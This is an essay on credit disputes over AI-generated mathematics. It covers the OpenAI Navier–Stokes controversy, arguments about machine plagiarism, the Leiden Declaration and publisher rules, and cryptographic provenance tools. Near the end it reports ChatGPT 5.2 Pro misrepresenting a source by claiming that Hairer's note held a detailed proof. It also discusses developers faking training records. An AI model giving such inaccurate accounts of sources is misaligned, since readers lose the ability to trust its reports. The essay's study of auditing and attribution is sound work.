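OpenAI's clearest denial concerns looking up chats. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on isolated computers without live web access. Sellke's answer to Thom covers looking up chats on either reading.

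An outside auditor could test these denials. Reading a stored chat normally leaves an entry in an access log, and the agents' own logs should show which files they opened. The auditor would need the complete logs, because a partial set could leave out the relevant entries.

A model trained on a conversation can learn from it even if nobody looks it up later. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of 8 September that, "while unlikely", it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. De-identified data could mean a whole draft with the name removed, or just a record of which answers users preferred, which would be far less likely to transmit a proof idea.

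The following evening, OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a much stronger statement. According to Smithsonian Magazine's quotation, the company "categorically" ruled out that anything Buckmaster had entered into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, through training or otherwise. This covers his prompts from about 9 July onward, including those from the weeks around the August breakthrough. It does not cover his earlier prompts, although the project had been going for about a year, or anything entered into other products. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) says the denial also covered Alpöge's prompts, but the quoted sentence names only Buckmaster.

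The dates alone do not rule out that the pair's chatbot conversations could have entered the training data. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, after the pair's breakthrough, and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. Whether the training data included any user conversations depends partly on the type of account. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that personal account holders can opt out. TNW lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether the company will release the agents' logs.

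An auditor could then search the training data for the drafts. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence that the model had not seen the argument than it would be for a published lemma, which may also appear in textbooks and lecture notes. An unpublished argument has few other ways into the data, though a colleague might have discussed it in another chat. Finding a draft would not prove that the model had used it, and retraining the model without the draft to check would be too expensive.

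Someone who tells a competitor "they are using a smooth force" narrows the search considerably, and can save months of work, without sharing a draft. At a press briefing, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". That denial covers the pair's text but not what someone might have heard about their approach. OpenAI's broader statement, that it did not see any of their work through any means, does not clearly cover a verbal hint either.

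OpenAI's best defence is that it gave versions C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others. All four versions are in the official statement, so no one needed a hint to try a smooth force. However, Buckmaster says he was told that the work had started on the unforced problem, so the dates of the prompts matter. If agents were already working on C and D on 1 or 2 September, a later hint could not explain why OpenAI tried those versions. If the company added them after 3 September, the change would need an explanation. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, so it should be able to establish the date. Investigators would also have to look at messages and interview staff, because the prompts would not reveal a conversation between two employees.

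News that a problem has been solved can justify spending more on the search for a proof, because it makes success seem more likely even though it contains no part of the proof. Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the Millennium problems because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one of them. Axios reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars.

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, and Bubeck says he was surprised to learn this on 6 September, when OpenAI already had its proof. The false report still led OpenAI to start the search. OpenAI also had a new model to test, and no one can tell from the records whether it would have tried the problem anyway. The question of whether a rumour prompted the search does not arise in Thom's case, because nobody was known to have found a non-sofic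 group before Astra.

### Access to the evidence

The Pioneer reported that, as of 12 September, OpenAI had not published the full agent logs or the materials behind its investigation of the Codex prompts. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the company's account of the two routes that involve user data.

Users may be able to obtain some of the evidence themselves. In *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, Dehaye (2026) urges mathematicians to make data-access requests to AI companies, combine them with technical audits, and analyse the answers together. Dehaye, a former number theorist, has used this approach to help Uber drivers obtain data about the algorithms that set their pay. In Thom's case, a request might show which conversations OpenAI had kept and what settings applied to them. It would be less useful for establishing influence, because OpenAI could disclose every stored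 chat and still be unable to determine what a model had learned from the chats.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, announced it and invited others to sign. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett quotes the declaration's description of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics.

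According to The Pioneer's summary, the letter criticises competition between companies for rewarding fast announcements over readable arguments, attribution and careful review. The Navier–Stokes dispute fits this description. Buckmaster and Alpöge published before they had turned the machine-written proofs into proper papers, and OpenAI published about twelve hours later. Authors working at that speed have little time to find out which ideas are new and whom to credit.

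Attribution does not seem to be the main concern of the Fields medallists' letter. The passage that Gowers (2026) presents as its principal argument in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* treats problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Gowers agrees with much of the letter but declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians can reasonably care more about solving problems. His objection is therefore not a defence of how AI companies handle credit.

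Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, told the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊 why the medallists wrote the letter within days (*数学在被毁灭？*, 2026). He said most of his colleagues had not expected events to move so fast, and they now needed to set rules for the future. He compared AI companies to people using an excavator at an archaeological site, who dig faster than workers with hand tools but may destroy valuable objects.

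Gamburd worries that mathematicians will respond by keeping their work secret, as many did before journals made publication the usual way to claim a result. In the 16th century, Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve cubic equations only after Cardano swore an oath of secrecy. Isaac Newton later sent Gottfried Leibniz his method of calculus as an anagram.

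## Whether such reuse is plagiarism, and who must credit the sources

A mathematician who copies a lemma from a colleague's paper without naming the source has plagiarised it. When a language model supplies the lemma, the person who publishes it may never have heard of the paper. Mossel regards such uncredited reuse as plagiarism too. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, argue that it often isn't, although the earlier author still loses credit.

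### Plagiarism without intent

Mossel's argument has three premises:

1. A proof, or a new way of framing a problem, is the work of its author.
2. Reproducing someone's work without attribution is plagiarism.
3. Language models often do this, and in general they cannot trace a passage back to the documents behind it.

He concludes that much of what models produce is "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution caused by the process of generating text, whatever the researcher intended. He exempts cases where a model cites its sources correctly, and he accepts that common knowledge belongs to nobody.

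The third premise needs evidence. Mossel can support it for exact wording by citing experiments in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got models to output passages from their training data. He writes only that he expects the same for proofs and research ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's study of machine-written research proposals supports this expectation but did not cover proofs.

The premise also requires that the model reproduced the earlier work rather than arriving at the same idea independently. Mossel's definition does not require intent, but it does require this copying, which nobody has established for most of the disputed proofs. His argument is a good reason to expect some plagiarism among hundreds of machine-written papers, but a proof's resemblance to an older one is not enough to show that it is plagiarised.

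Mossel adds that the same abilities make deliberate plagiarism easy. He imagines an agent told to survey a major conference's latest proceedings and combine the results into a new submission without naming its sources. The existing concept of plagiarism covers that case, because a person gave the instructions and is to blame.

### Lost credit without a plagiarist

Earp and colleagues imagine a researcher who types fragments of an argument into ChatGPT and gets back a paragraph that seems to express exactly what the researcher had in mind. It closely follows a forgotten paper, "Smith (1975)", which the researcher has never read and the model does not mention. Their argument is roughly this:

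1. Conventional plagiarism requires someone who copied on purpose or was careless about sources.
2. The researcher did neither and could not have cited an unknown paper.
3. The model is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame.
4. Smith's ideas nevertheless shaped the essay, and she gets no credit for them.

They call the result a "perpetratorless crime". Plagiarism usually involves two wrongs: one person gets credit they have not earned, and another loses credit they deserve. A researcher who openly discloses the use of ChatGPT avoids taking unearned credit, but Smith still loses the credit owed for the original work.

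Failing to credit a source can also harm readers. Suppose García found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller corrected it in 1981. Readers who don't know that the argument is Smith's are unlikely to find either paper, and may repeat the error or waste time correcting it again.

A proof's origin matters less when readers can check the proof for themselves. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) compare two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. Because the papers are identical, their origins need not affect the knowledge they provide. Hadari and Koberda think part of the unease about machine-written papers concerns authorship, responsibility and attention. But even a correct proof is more useful with its sources, since a reader who knows where a lemma comes from can look for stronger versions of it.

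The weakest premise in Earp and colleagues' argument is that the researcher was not careless. People who publish machine-written mathematics now have good reason to know that it may repeat earlier work, so failing to search for sources is careless. Earp and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that scholars treat a model's text as a draft and check it against the literature. Their conclusion fits a researcher who searched properly and still missed Smith, but not OpenAI's sphere-packing manuscript, because the obvious search terms led to the paper by Cohn and Miller.

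Earp and colleagues also say that blame depends on how Smith's ideas reached the model. A user is clearly at fault if they uploaded her article, or a paper citing it, and failed to read it properly. If the model found the article through a web search, there was a link to the source, and either the tool or the user failed to follow it up. Everyone involved can be unaware of the source only when the ideas come from the model's weights.

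### Forgetting and coincidence

People also absorb ideas and forget where they came from. Berry (2025) makes this objection to Earp and colleagues in *Provenance Anxiety*. He describes a scholar's "own" ideas as assemblages of half-remembered reading, classroom discussions and conference conversations. Listing every influence would produce a bibliography longer than the article. He argues that language models merely expose a fiction about individual authorship that academics have always maintained, and that the provenance problem "vanishes" once we give up that fiction.

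Berry's objection defeats any demand that a proof name everything that influenced it. But neither Mossel nor Earp and colleagues rely on that demand, because they are concerned with distinctive work that has an identifiable author. Mathematicians already expect a proof to cite such work, even if the work did not influence it.

Human forgetting does not excuse the loss of credit either. Earp and colleagues describe a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, has forgotten her, and passes on her idea as advice, so that Smith again loses credit. They concede that this kind of loss existed before AI, and that AI changes its possible scale and leaves no colleague who could share the blame. Berry's comparison therefore refutes the claim that machines have created an entirely new kind of wrong, but not the claim that Smith has lost something.

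The comparison causes more trouble for Mossel. If intent is irrelevant, everyone who honestly forgets a source is a plagiarist. He could accept that, but "plagiarism" would then cover so many innocent mistakes that calling someone a plagiarist could not by itself justify punishing them.

Berry also claims that a model's output does not contain Smith's ideas in any recoverable form. That is too strong in general, since some models can reproduce whole books almost word for word, but he may be right about a single obscure paper. Earp and colleagues make a similar point by comparing three kinds of source. Models are likely to repeat the Bible verbatim because it appears so often in their training data. A well-known paper in a small field probably contributes to an output that reflects its main ideas. An output that matches Smith's forgotten paper might have been the same if she had never written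 it.

The authors who most need a citation are often the ones whose influence is hardest to prove. If the match with Smith's work is a coincidence, Earp and colleagues' argument does not show that she was wronged, because it assumes that her work played a causal role. She should still get the citation once somebody finds her paper, because she was first.

### Common knowledge and new combinations

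Mossel's exemption for common knowledge covers the handshake argument, which needs no citation, and much of what a model writes in an ordinary proof. But a particular use of a standard technique may not be common knowledge. The Mellin transform is in textbooks, for example, but its use on Cohn–Elkies functions had an earlier source. Readers often can't tell the difference from a model's output. The objection therefore answers both versions of the charge for many routine steps, but not for the steps that mathematicians complain about.

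A proof can be new even if all its main ingredients are old, which is a problem for Mossel's contrast between reasoning and plagiarism. Astra's proof that a non-sofic group exists openly relies on published theorems, so it combines retrieval with apparently new reasoning without being plagiarism. Another author could prove a new theorem using a lemma taken from somebody else without credit.

The objection therefore shows that it is wrong to treat reasoning and plagiarism as the only two possibilities. It does not refute Earp and colleagues, who can accept that the researcher's essay is new as a whole and still ask for credit for Smith's part. The same applies to Mossel's imagined agent, which does ordinary research when it combines other people's results but is at fault for hiding where they came from.

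### Adding the citation later

Adding a missing reference in a later version is a fair remedy for an honest oversight. On Earp and colleagues' account, it restores much of the credit the earlier author lost. The first version was still plagiarism on Mossel's definition, but a prompt correction is a good reason not to punish anyone. A correction is no defence if the omission was deliberate, as Miller alleged in OpenAI's case.

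But a correction depends on someone recognising the idea. Miller is an active researcher and recognised his own work within two days. The author of a forgotten paper from 1975 may have retired or died, and few others will know the argument. With 722 manuscripts released at once, even active researchers could miss a reused idea. Relying on complaints also leaves the work of finding sources to the people whose ideas were reused.

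*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three functions of citation: verification, credit and provenance. Adding Smith's paper to the references afterwards serves only verification and credit.

### Authors' duties under the Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, came out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists in September 2025. A smaller working group wrote it over the following eight months. Three of its recommendations concern credit:

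- **Citations.** Responsibility for complete and accurate citations of relevant earlier work "remains exclusively with the human authors", as does responsibility for correctness.
- **Authorship.** Credit and responsibility belong to people and should not go to automated systems.
- **Effort.** Because AI tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas, authors must actively look for the sources that made a result possible. If they cannot attribute it satisfactorily, they should state this in the publication.

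These recommendations largely close the gap that Earp and colleagues identify. The declaration makes authors responsible for correcting the references even if nobody is to blame for the omission. A researcher who unknowingly publishes Smith's argument must credit her on learning of her paper, but does not have to admit to plagiarism first.

A statement that attribution was impossible is more useful than silence, because it warns readers not to assume that an uncited step is original. Earp and colleagues suggest similar wording, warning that a model's training data may have included substantially similar work. But if every paper carried the same general warning, readers would not learn which steps were doubtful. A note about a particular lemma and the searches made for its source would be more informative.

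Authors can search the literature, but only the developer of a closed model can search its training data. It is reasonable to hold authors responsible for correcting their own papers, but less reasonable to put all the blame on them when the developer has evidence they cannot access.

The declaration also warns developers that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the human work they draw on, which undermines the traditional system of attribution. It adds that some companies obtained their data by violating copyright or by exploiting licences not designed with AI in mind. It calls for collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no formal say in corporate decisions, so it can only appeal to the companies.

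The declaration asks professional organisations to oppose training models on authors' work without consent. Mossel considers going further, either by restricting the use of scientific work in commercial models until those models attribute their sources reliably, or by delaying the work's public release. A delay would give companies less opportunity to train on new work, but it would also make the work harder for other mathematicians to find and cite.

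### What OpenAI takes responsibility for

In a statement accompanying its August results, OpenAI argued that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". It said its staff took responsibility for correctness, but it did not mention citations.

The mathematician Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group behind the declaration, replied in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He quotes another of the declaration's authors, who described OpenAI's position as "all responsibility and no credit". He also points to the authorship rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes leading computer science journals.

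| | Who can be an author | Who answers for correctness | Who answers for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | People | The authors | The authors |
| OpenAI's August statement | No person, if AI generated the whole proof | OpenAI's staff | Not mentioned |
| ACM rules | Identifiable people who made a substantial intellectual contribution | Every author | Every author |

OpenAI has a point about authorship, since readers normally assume that the people named at the top of a paper had the ideas, and by OpenAI's account, its staff did not. But the company's concern about misrepresentation also applies to sources, because it is misleading to describe a proof as generated entirely by AI if one of its main steps came from someone's paper.

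It is easier to take responsibility for a proof's correctness than for its bibliography. Staff can use a Lean certificate to vouch for a proof they don't fully understand. No comparable certificate exists for a bibliography, so someone has to search the literature and judge which papers count as sources.

Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors if it wants to publish in an ACM journal. One of his readers would instead let AI systems be co-authors, with the human authors responsible for everything. Another argues that whoever gets the credit for a publication should also take the blame for its faults, and that blaming software is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. Under either proposal, people or companies would have to answer for missing citations.

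OpenAI should be responsible for crediting the sources of the proofs it releases. It chose to publish them, and it has the model, the training data and the money for a literature search. It also told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, which include citing earlier work.

The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study reached a similar view. Its nine members explain on their website, AGMAI, that OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external board, but they formed an independent group instead and take no payment for the work. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, they ask AI labs to search the literature themselves before release. They accept that current models may not attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do, but say labs should still do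 the best they can, and should help pay for the work if mathematicians have to improve the attribution afterwards.

### Rules for preprints and journals

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv before a journal publishes them. In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, posted the server's rule on responsibility for those papers (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". This explicitly includes plagiarised content and incorrect references from AI tools. Under the rule, the researcher in Earp and colleagues' example is responsible for the paragraph that matches Smith's paper.

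arXiv's penalty covers only part of what authors are responsible for. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. An invented reference can be such evidence, but a missing one seldom is, because careful authors also overlook papers. The rule therefore works better against false citations than against uncredited ideas. Even for false citations, research integrity experts doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

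The number of papers makes checking harder. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. These submissions generated nearly 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv introduced new limits on how many papers people can submit, as a temporary measure while it improves its moderation. The limits may give moderators more time, but they do not make uncredited ideas easier to recognise.

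Journal publishers have concentrated on disclosure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) notes that every major publisher, including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, has required authors to disclose their use of AI since 2023. In the fields where researchers have measured compliance, only 1 to 2 percent of papers disclose AI use, although such use is widespread. Authors have a reason not to disclose it, since one study found that readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew that AI had helped. These figures come largely from medicine, and disclosure may be more common in mathematics.

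Even an honest disclosure may reveal little. In September 2026, either Hadari or Koberda gave a journal a brief opinion on a paper whose author acknowledged AI's help. The acknowledgment was too vague to show whether AI had written the whole paper. Publishing every prompt would be more informative, but Earp and colleagues consider it impractical. A day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, some may contain private information, and people may write less freely if they know others will read the record. Neither kind of disclosure would identify Smith as a source.

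The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organisation, planned to endorse the Leiden Declaration on its release, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's Committee on Publishing, called the declaration a starting point for discussion and decisions. The declaration can guide journals that write their own rules, but it has no penalties for authors or companies that ignore it.

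### The call to stop working with OpenAI

Some mathematicians want to go further than rules on attribution. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its founding in September, asks members to pledge publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. Members can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. The association had 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of whom do their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

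The day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, the association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. It mentions lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of plagiarism and copyright infringement, but identifies no uncredited source in the manuscripts. Its main complaints are that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had disregarded the norms of research, so better citations alone would not satisfy the association.

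The association also accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise. The group began its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. But most of the document explains how companies should release results if they run such tests anyway, and OpenAI followed some of that advice. Mathematicians who join the boycott would have less influence over how the company credits earlier work, unless losing their cooperation persuades it to change.

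## How provenance could be made checkable

Most disputes over machine proofs depend on records that only the developer has or that nobody kept. Developers could keep better records, and cryptography would let outsiders check some of them without seeing the contents. Mathematicians can also test a model under conditions that rule out particular sources in advance.

### Logging the run

A run log lists, in order, everything that entered or left a model while it worked. This includes the prompts, the model's output, every search, every document it opened and every message from a person. The software that runs the model, not the model, should write the log.

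OpenAI published no such log for its first attempts at First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that the mathematicians running it have solved but not published. According to the company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The company later added sample prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models", but readers cannot tell from these whether the real prompts contained hints.

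To make a log hard to alter, the software can chain its entries together:

```
h₁ = H(start, time₁, entry₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, time₂, entry₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, time₃, entry₃)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string called its hash. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. At the end of the run, the operator signs the last hash with a private key and gets a dated receipt from an outside time-stamping service. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the recomputed last hash will no longer match the signed copy.

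The signature does not show that the log is complete. An operator could leave out a document before computing the hashes, or run the model many times and log only the attempt that looks most independent. A log is therefore more convincing if somebody else runs the model.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how First Proof's organisers tested four systems on ten problems, using servers they rented themselves. Each system received the same input file and had 24 hours to write its solutions without human help. The organisers then published the logs, the systems' code, their solutions and the referees' reports. The servers cost less than $35 in total, and the models cost between $117 and $4,799 per system.

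Logs also take up little storage space. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results took 1 to 20 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 4 to 80 megabytes of text, so complete logs for all 372 results would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

A standard format for such records already exists. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes how people, programs and activities produced a piece of data. If a model opened an invented paper, Ito (2019), and then wrote a lemma, the record could contain these lines:

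```
activity(run7, 2026-06-10T10:00:00, 2026-06-10T11:30:00)
entity(ito2019)
entity(lemma2)
used(run7, ito2019, 2026-06-10T10:31:00)
wasGeneratedBy(lemma2, run7, 2026-06-10T10:40:00)
wasDerivedFrom(lemma2, ito2019)
```

Software can write the first five lines automatically. The last line is a judgment, because a model can open a paper without drawing on it. PROV's rules do not allow a program to infer that the lemma came from the paper just because the run used the paper and produced the lemma.

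Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that AI systems for scientific research seldom release the traces and intermediate outputs needed to check their results. They also discuss a proposal by Yin and colleagues for agents to record events and link them to the claims in a manuscript. Yin and colleagues outlined a program to check these records but did not build it.

Even a complete record of a run would leave out the model's training, as Aletheia's logs do. Two systems in First Proof's second batch solved a problem in computability theory with arguments close to work by the mathematician Turetsky, whom they did not cite. The referees thought it reasonably likely that the systems had encountered his work, partly because the title of one of his papers shared keywords with the problem. A log could show whether a system opened that paper during the run, but not whether the paper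 was in its training data.

### Committing to a proof before publishing it

A mathematician who wants to record the date of a discovery without revealing it can use a hash as a modern version of Newton's anagram:

1. Choose a long random value r.
2. Compute c = H(r, proof) and publish c somewhere that reliably records the date.
3. Later, publish r and the proof, so that anyone can recompute c and compare.

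The author cannot swap in a different proof later, because it would give a different hash. The random value prevents a rival from confirming a guess at the proof. For the equation x² = 61y² + 1, for example, the whole proof is little more than two numbers. Without the random value, a rival who suspected the answer could hash it and see whether it matched c.

A commitment takes almost no effort, and First Proof used a similar method. The organisers encrypted their own solutions to the first ten problems on 5 February and released them on 13 February, so they could show that they had the answers before anyone else sent in a solution (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

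The opened commitment proves that the file existed by a certain date. It does not show who wrote the file or what the author had read, so someone who copied a colleague's draft could commit to it as easily as the colleague could. The committed draft may also be flawed, and if the author later fixes a gap in it, the commitment covers only the version with the gap.

A commitment also does not secure priority, because it is not a publication. Pauli had a dated manuscript, but Yang–Mills theory is not named after him. In the dispute over fluid equations, commitments from both sides could have established the dates of drafts and prompts, but not whether anyone passed on a hint.

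### Proving possession without showing the proof

Readers can't tell whether the committed file contains a valid proof until the author opens the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof can show this earlier. It is a cryptographic certificate that convinces a reader that its maker knows something, while revealing little else.

In *zkPi*, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh describe the first system that produces short certificates of this kind for Lean theorems. Lean's kernel checks a proof by applying many small rules to its proof term. The system lists every rule application and encodes the check as a large set of equations that have a solution only if each rule was applied correctly. A cryptographic program then turns the solution into a 240-byte certificate, whatever the length of the proof.

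The certificate shows the reader the theorem, the axioms, an upper limit on the number of steps, and which inductive definitions the proof uses. Inductive definitions build objects step by step, as one builds the whole numbers from zero. The argument and its lemmas remain secret.

| Theorem | Time to make the certificate | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" | 23 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
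| Handshaking lemma | 59 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| A version of the pigeonhole principle | 3.9 minutes | 0.96 seconds |
| A theorem about a sorting program | 49 minutes | 26 seconds |

These times exclude a one-off setup, which took under three minutes for the handshaking lemma and about five and a half hours for the sorting program. Other proofs of similar size can reuse the setup.

Laufer and colleagues also tested the system on 1,000 theorems from each of two Lean libraries, using a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per theorem. The system succeeded for 57.9 percent of the theorems from Lean's standard library but only 14.1 percent of those from Mathlib. More than half of the Mathlib theorems exhausted the memory, and another fifth used quotients, a construction the system does not support. Memory use is high partly because the system proves each theorem from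 first principles, while Lean's kernel can rely on theorems it has already checked.

A student project at MIT avoids the problem of unsupported features by running an existing checker for the whole Lean language inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports certificates of about 4 kilobytes, which took 15 to 19 minutes to make and 0.3 seconds to check. The test theorems were very simple, such as n + m = m + n, and Lean can check their proofs directly in under three milliseconds. Much of the time needed to make a certificate goes into a final step that takes the same time however long the proof is, but the earlier steps take longer for longer proofs, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a proof with hundreds of thousands of lines would take.

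Errors in the checking program can also undermine the certificate. Wang and colleagues mention that Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and exploited them to make a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm that it did not have.

A mathematician who fears losing credit could use a certificate of this kind to convince a journal or a rival company that a theorem has a proof without revealing the method, though learning that a proof exists might still prompt the rival to start its own search. But the certificate hides the information a reader would need to trace the proof's sources, and anyone who had stolen the Lean file could produce an equally valid one. The certificate can therefore establish that someone has the proof, but questions of attribution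 have to wait until the proof is public.

### Opening the training data

Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should release four things:

| Disclosure | What others could do with it |
|---|---|
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model |
| Training data, indexed for searching | Look for the result or a close variant |
| The model's design and weights | Run the same prompt on the same model |
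| The transcript of prompts and responses | See what the user contributed |

He thinks the transcript is the easiest to provide, because researchers can run experiments on their own. He thinks the data is perhaps the most important. IBM releases the first three for its Granite models.

Many chatbots carry summaries from one conversation into the next, so a hint from an earlier chat may influence an answer without appearing in the transcript. Mossel therefore asks for the context of every chat that contributed to the result. He also wants access to the failed attempts, since a success rate means little if nobody reports the failures.

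Releasing a model's weights also preserves the version used in an experiment. Developers update most large models continuously, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment later. OpenAI's attempts at the first ten First Proof problems are an extreme case, because the company prompted successive versions of a model that was still in training. To repeat those attempts, a later user would have to know which version produced which proof.

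If a company offered a searchable index instead of the data itself, users would have to trust that the index was complete. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) notes that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their training data, but typically made general claims nobody could check.

### Proving what went into training

One way to check such a claim is to repeat part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method known as proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves three things during training: the current weights W, a list I of the data used in that stage, and any further settings A that the calculation needs. A verifier picks a stage, repeats the training with the listed data and compares the result with the next saved weights:

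```
start from Wᵢ  →  train on the data in Iᵢ  →  obtain W′

accept if W′ is close enough to Wᵢ₊₁
```

The results need not be identical, because computers can round the same calculation differently. Repeating every stage would take as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would check a sample. If the developer divided training into 1,000 stages and falsified one, a verifier who repeated 20 stages chosen at random would have a 2 percent chance of including the falsified one, and would use about 2 percent of the original computation.

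Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. In one of their two main tools, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. This stops the developer from trying many seeds and keeping one that makes a false record look plausible.

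The other tool relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits the texts it has just trained on unusually well. A verifier can take the weights saved after a training stage and measure how well the model predicts the texts listed for that stage. If the model predicts the listed texts no better than comparable ones from elsewhere, the developer probably did not use the listed texts at that stage. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

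These methods are better at confirming that listed data was used than at proving that no other data was. In a dispute over an unpublished draft, the developer needs to show that the draft was not in the training data, but a few extra pages among trillions of tokens might change the weights by less than the differences the verifier has to tolerate.

Authors can prepare their own test by planting a marker in a draft. A marker is a random string that nobody would write by chance, such as "tolv-4417-quern-0926". The author generates 1,000 strings in the same way, puts one in the draft and keeps the other 999 secret. The author can later check whether a model gives the planted string a higher probability than all the others, which would happen by luck only 1 time in 1,000.

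This gives a fairer comparison than membership inference on the lemma's own wording, but it has practical weaknesses:

- A model may not learn a string that it processes only once, so the author should repeat the marker in every draft.
- The test requires the model's probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.
- A developer can delete odd strings while cleaning the data and keep the mathematics, so a negative result proves little.

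A positive result would be good evidence that the draft, or something copied from it, was in the training data. That would be useful to someone like Thom, who could not check whether a company had followed his privacy settings.

### Letting an outsider inspect the records

Companies have commercial reasons not to publish their weights, data and logs, but they could show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A company could publish the latest hash of its log each day without revealing the log's contents. If somebody later complained, the auditor could use the published hashes to check that the company had not rewritten the log, then search the log and the training data for the disputed draft. The auditor would need to report only the searches and their results.

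The value of such an audit depends on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor sees every log. Independence is a practical problem even for small projects. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies but does not use them to pay its editors or directors. Mathematicians who contributed problems to the second batch also had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies while involved.

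### Testing models on results they cannot have seen

Researchers can rule out some sources by their dates. To test whether a model could reach a result without a particular paper, they can take a model whose training data ends before the paper appeared, block its web access and give it only the problem. If the model still finds the proof, it did not need that paper.

The test cannot show whether a proof drew on older sources. A result may also circulate in talks, drafts or lecture notes long before publication. A developer can continue to train a model after its stated cutoff, so the test is most reliable with fixed, public weights. A failure is also hard to interpret, because an older model may be too weak to find the proof.

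First Proof instead uses problems with unpublished answers. Its organisers ask mathematicians for questions from their own research that they have already solved, but whose solutions have never appeared online or in a public forum. A model therefore cannot copy the finished answer, even with web access.

Keeping an answer private was difficult in the first batch. The mathematician Martin Hairer had posted a short note on his website, sketching a proof of the result behind his question. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the note, quoted it and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.

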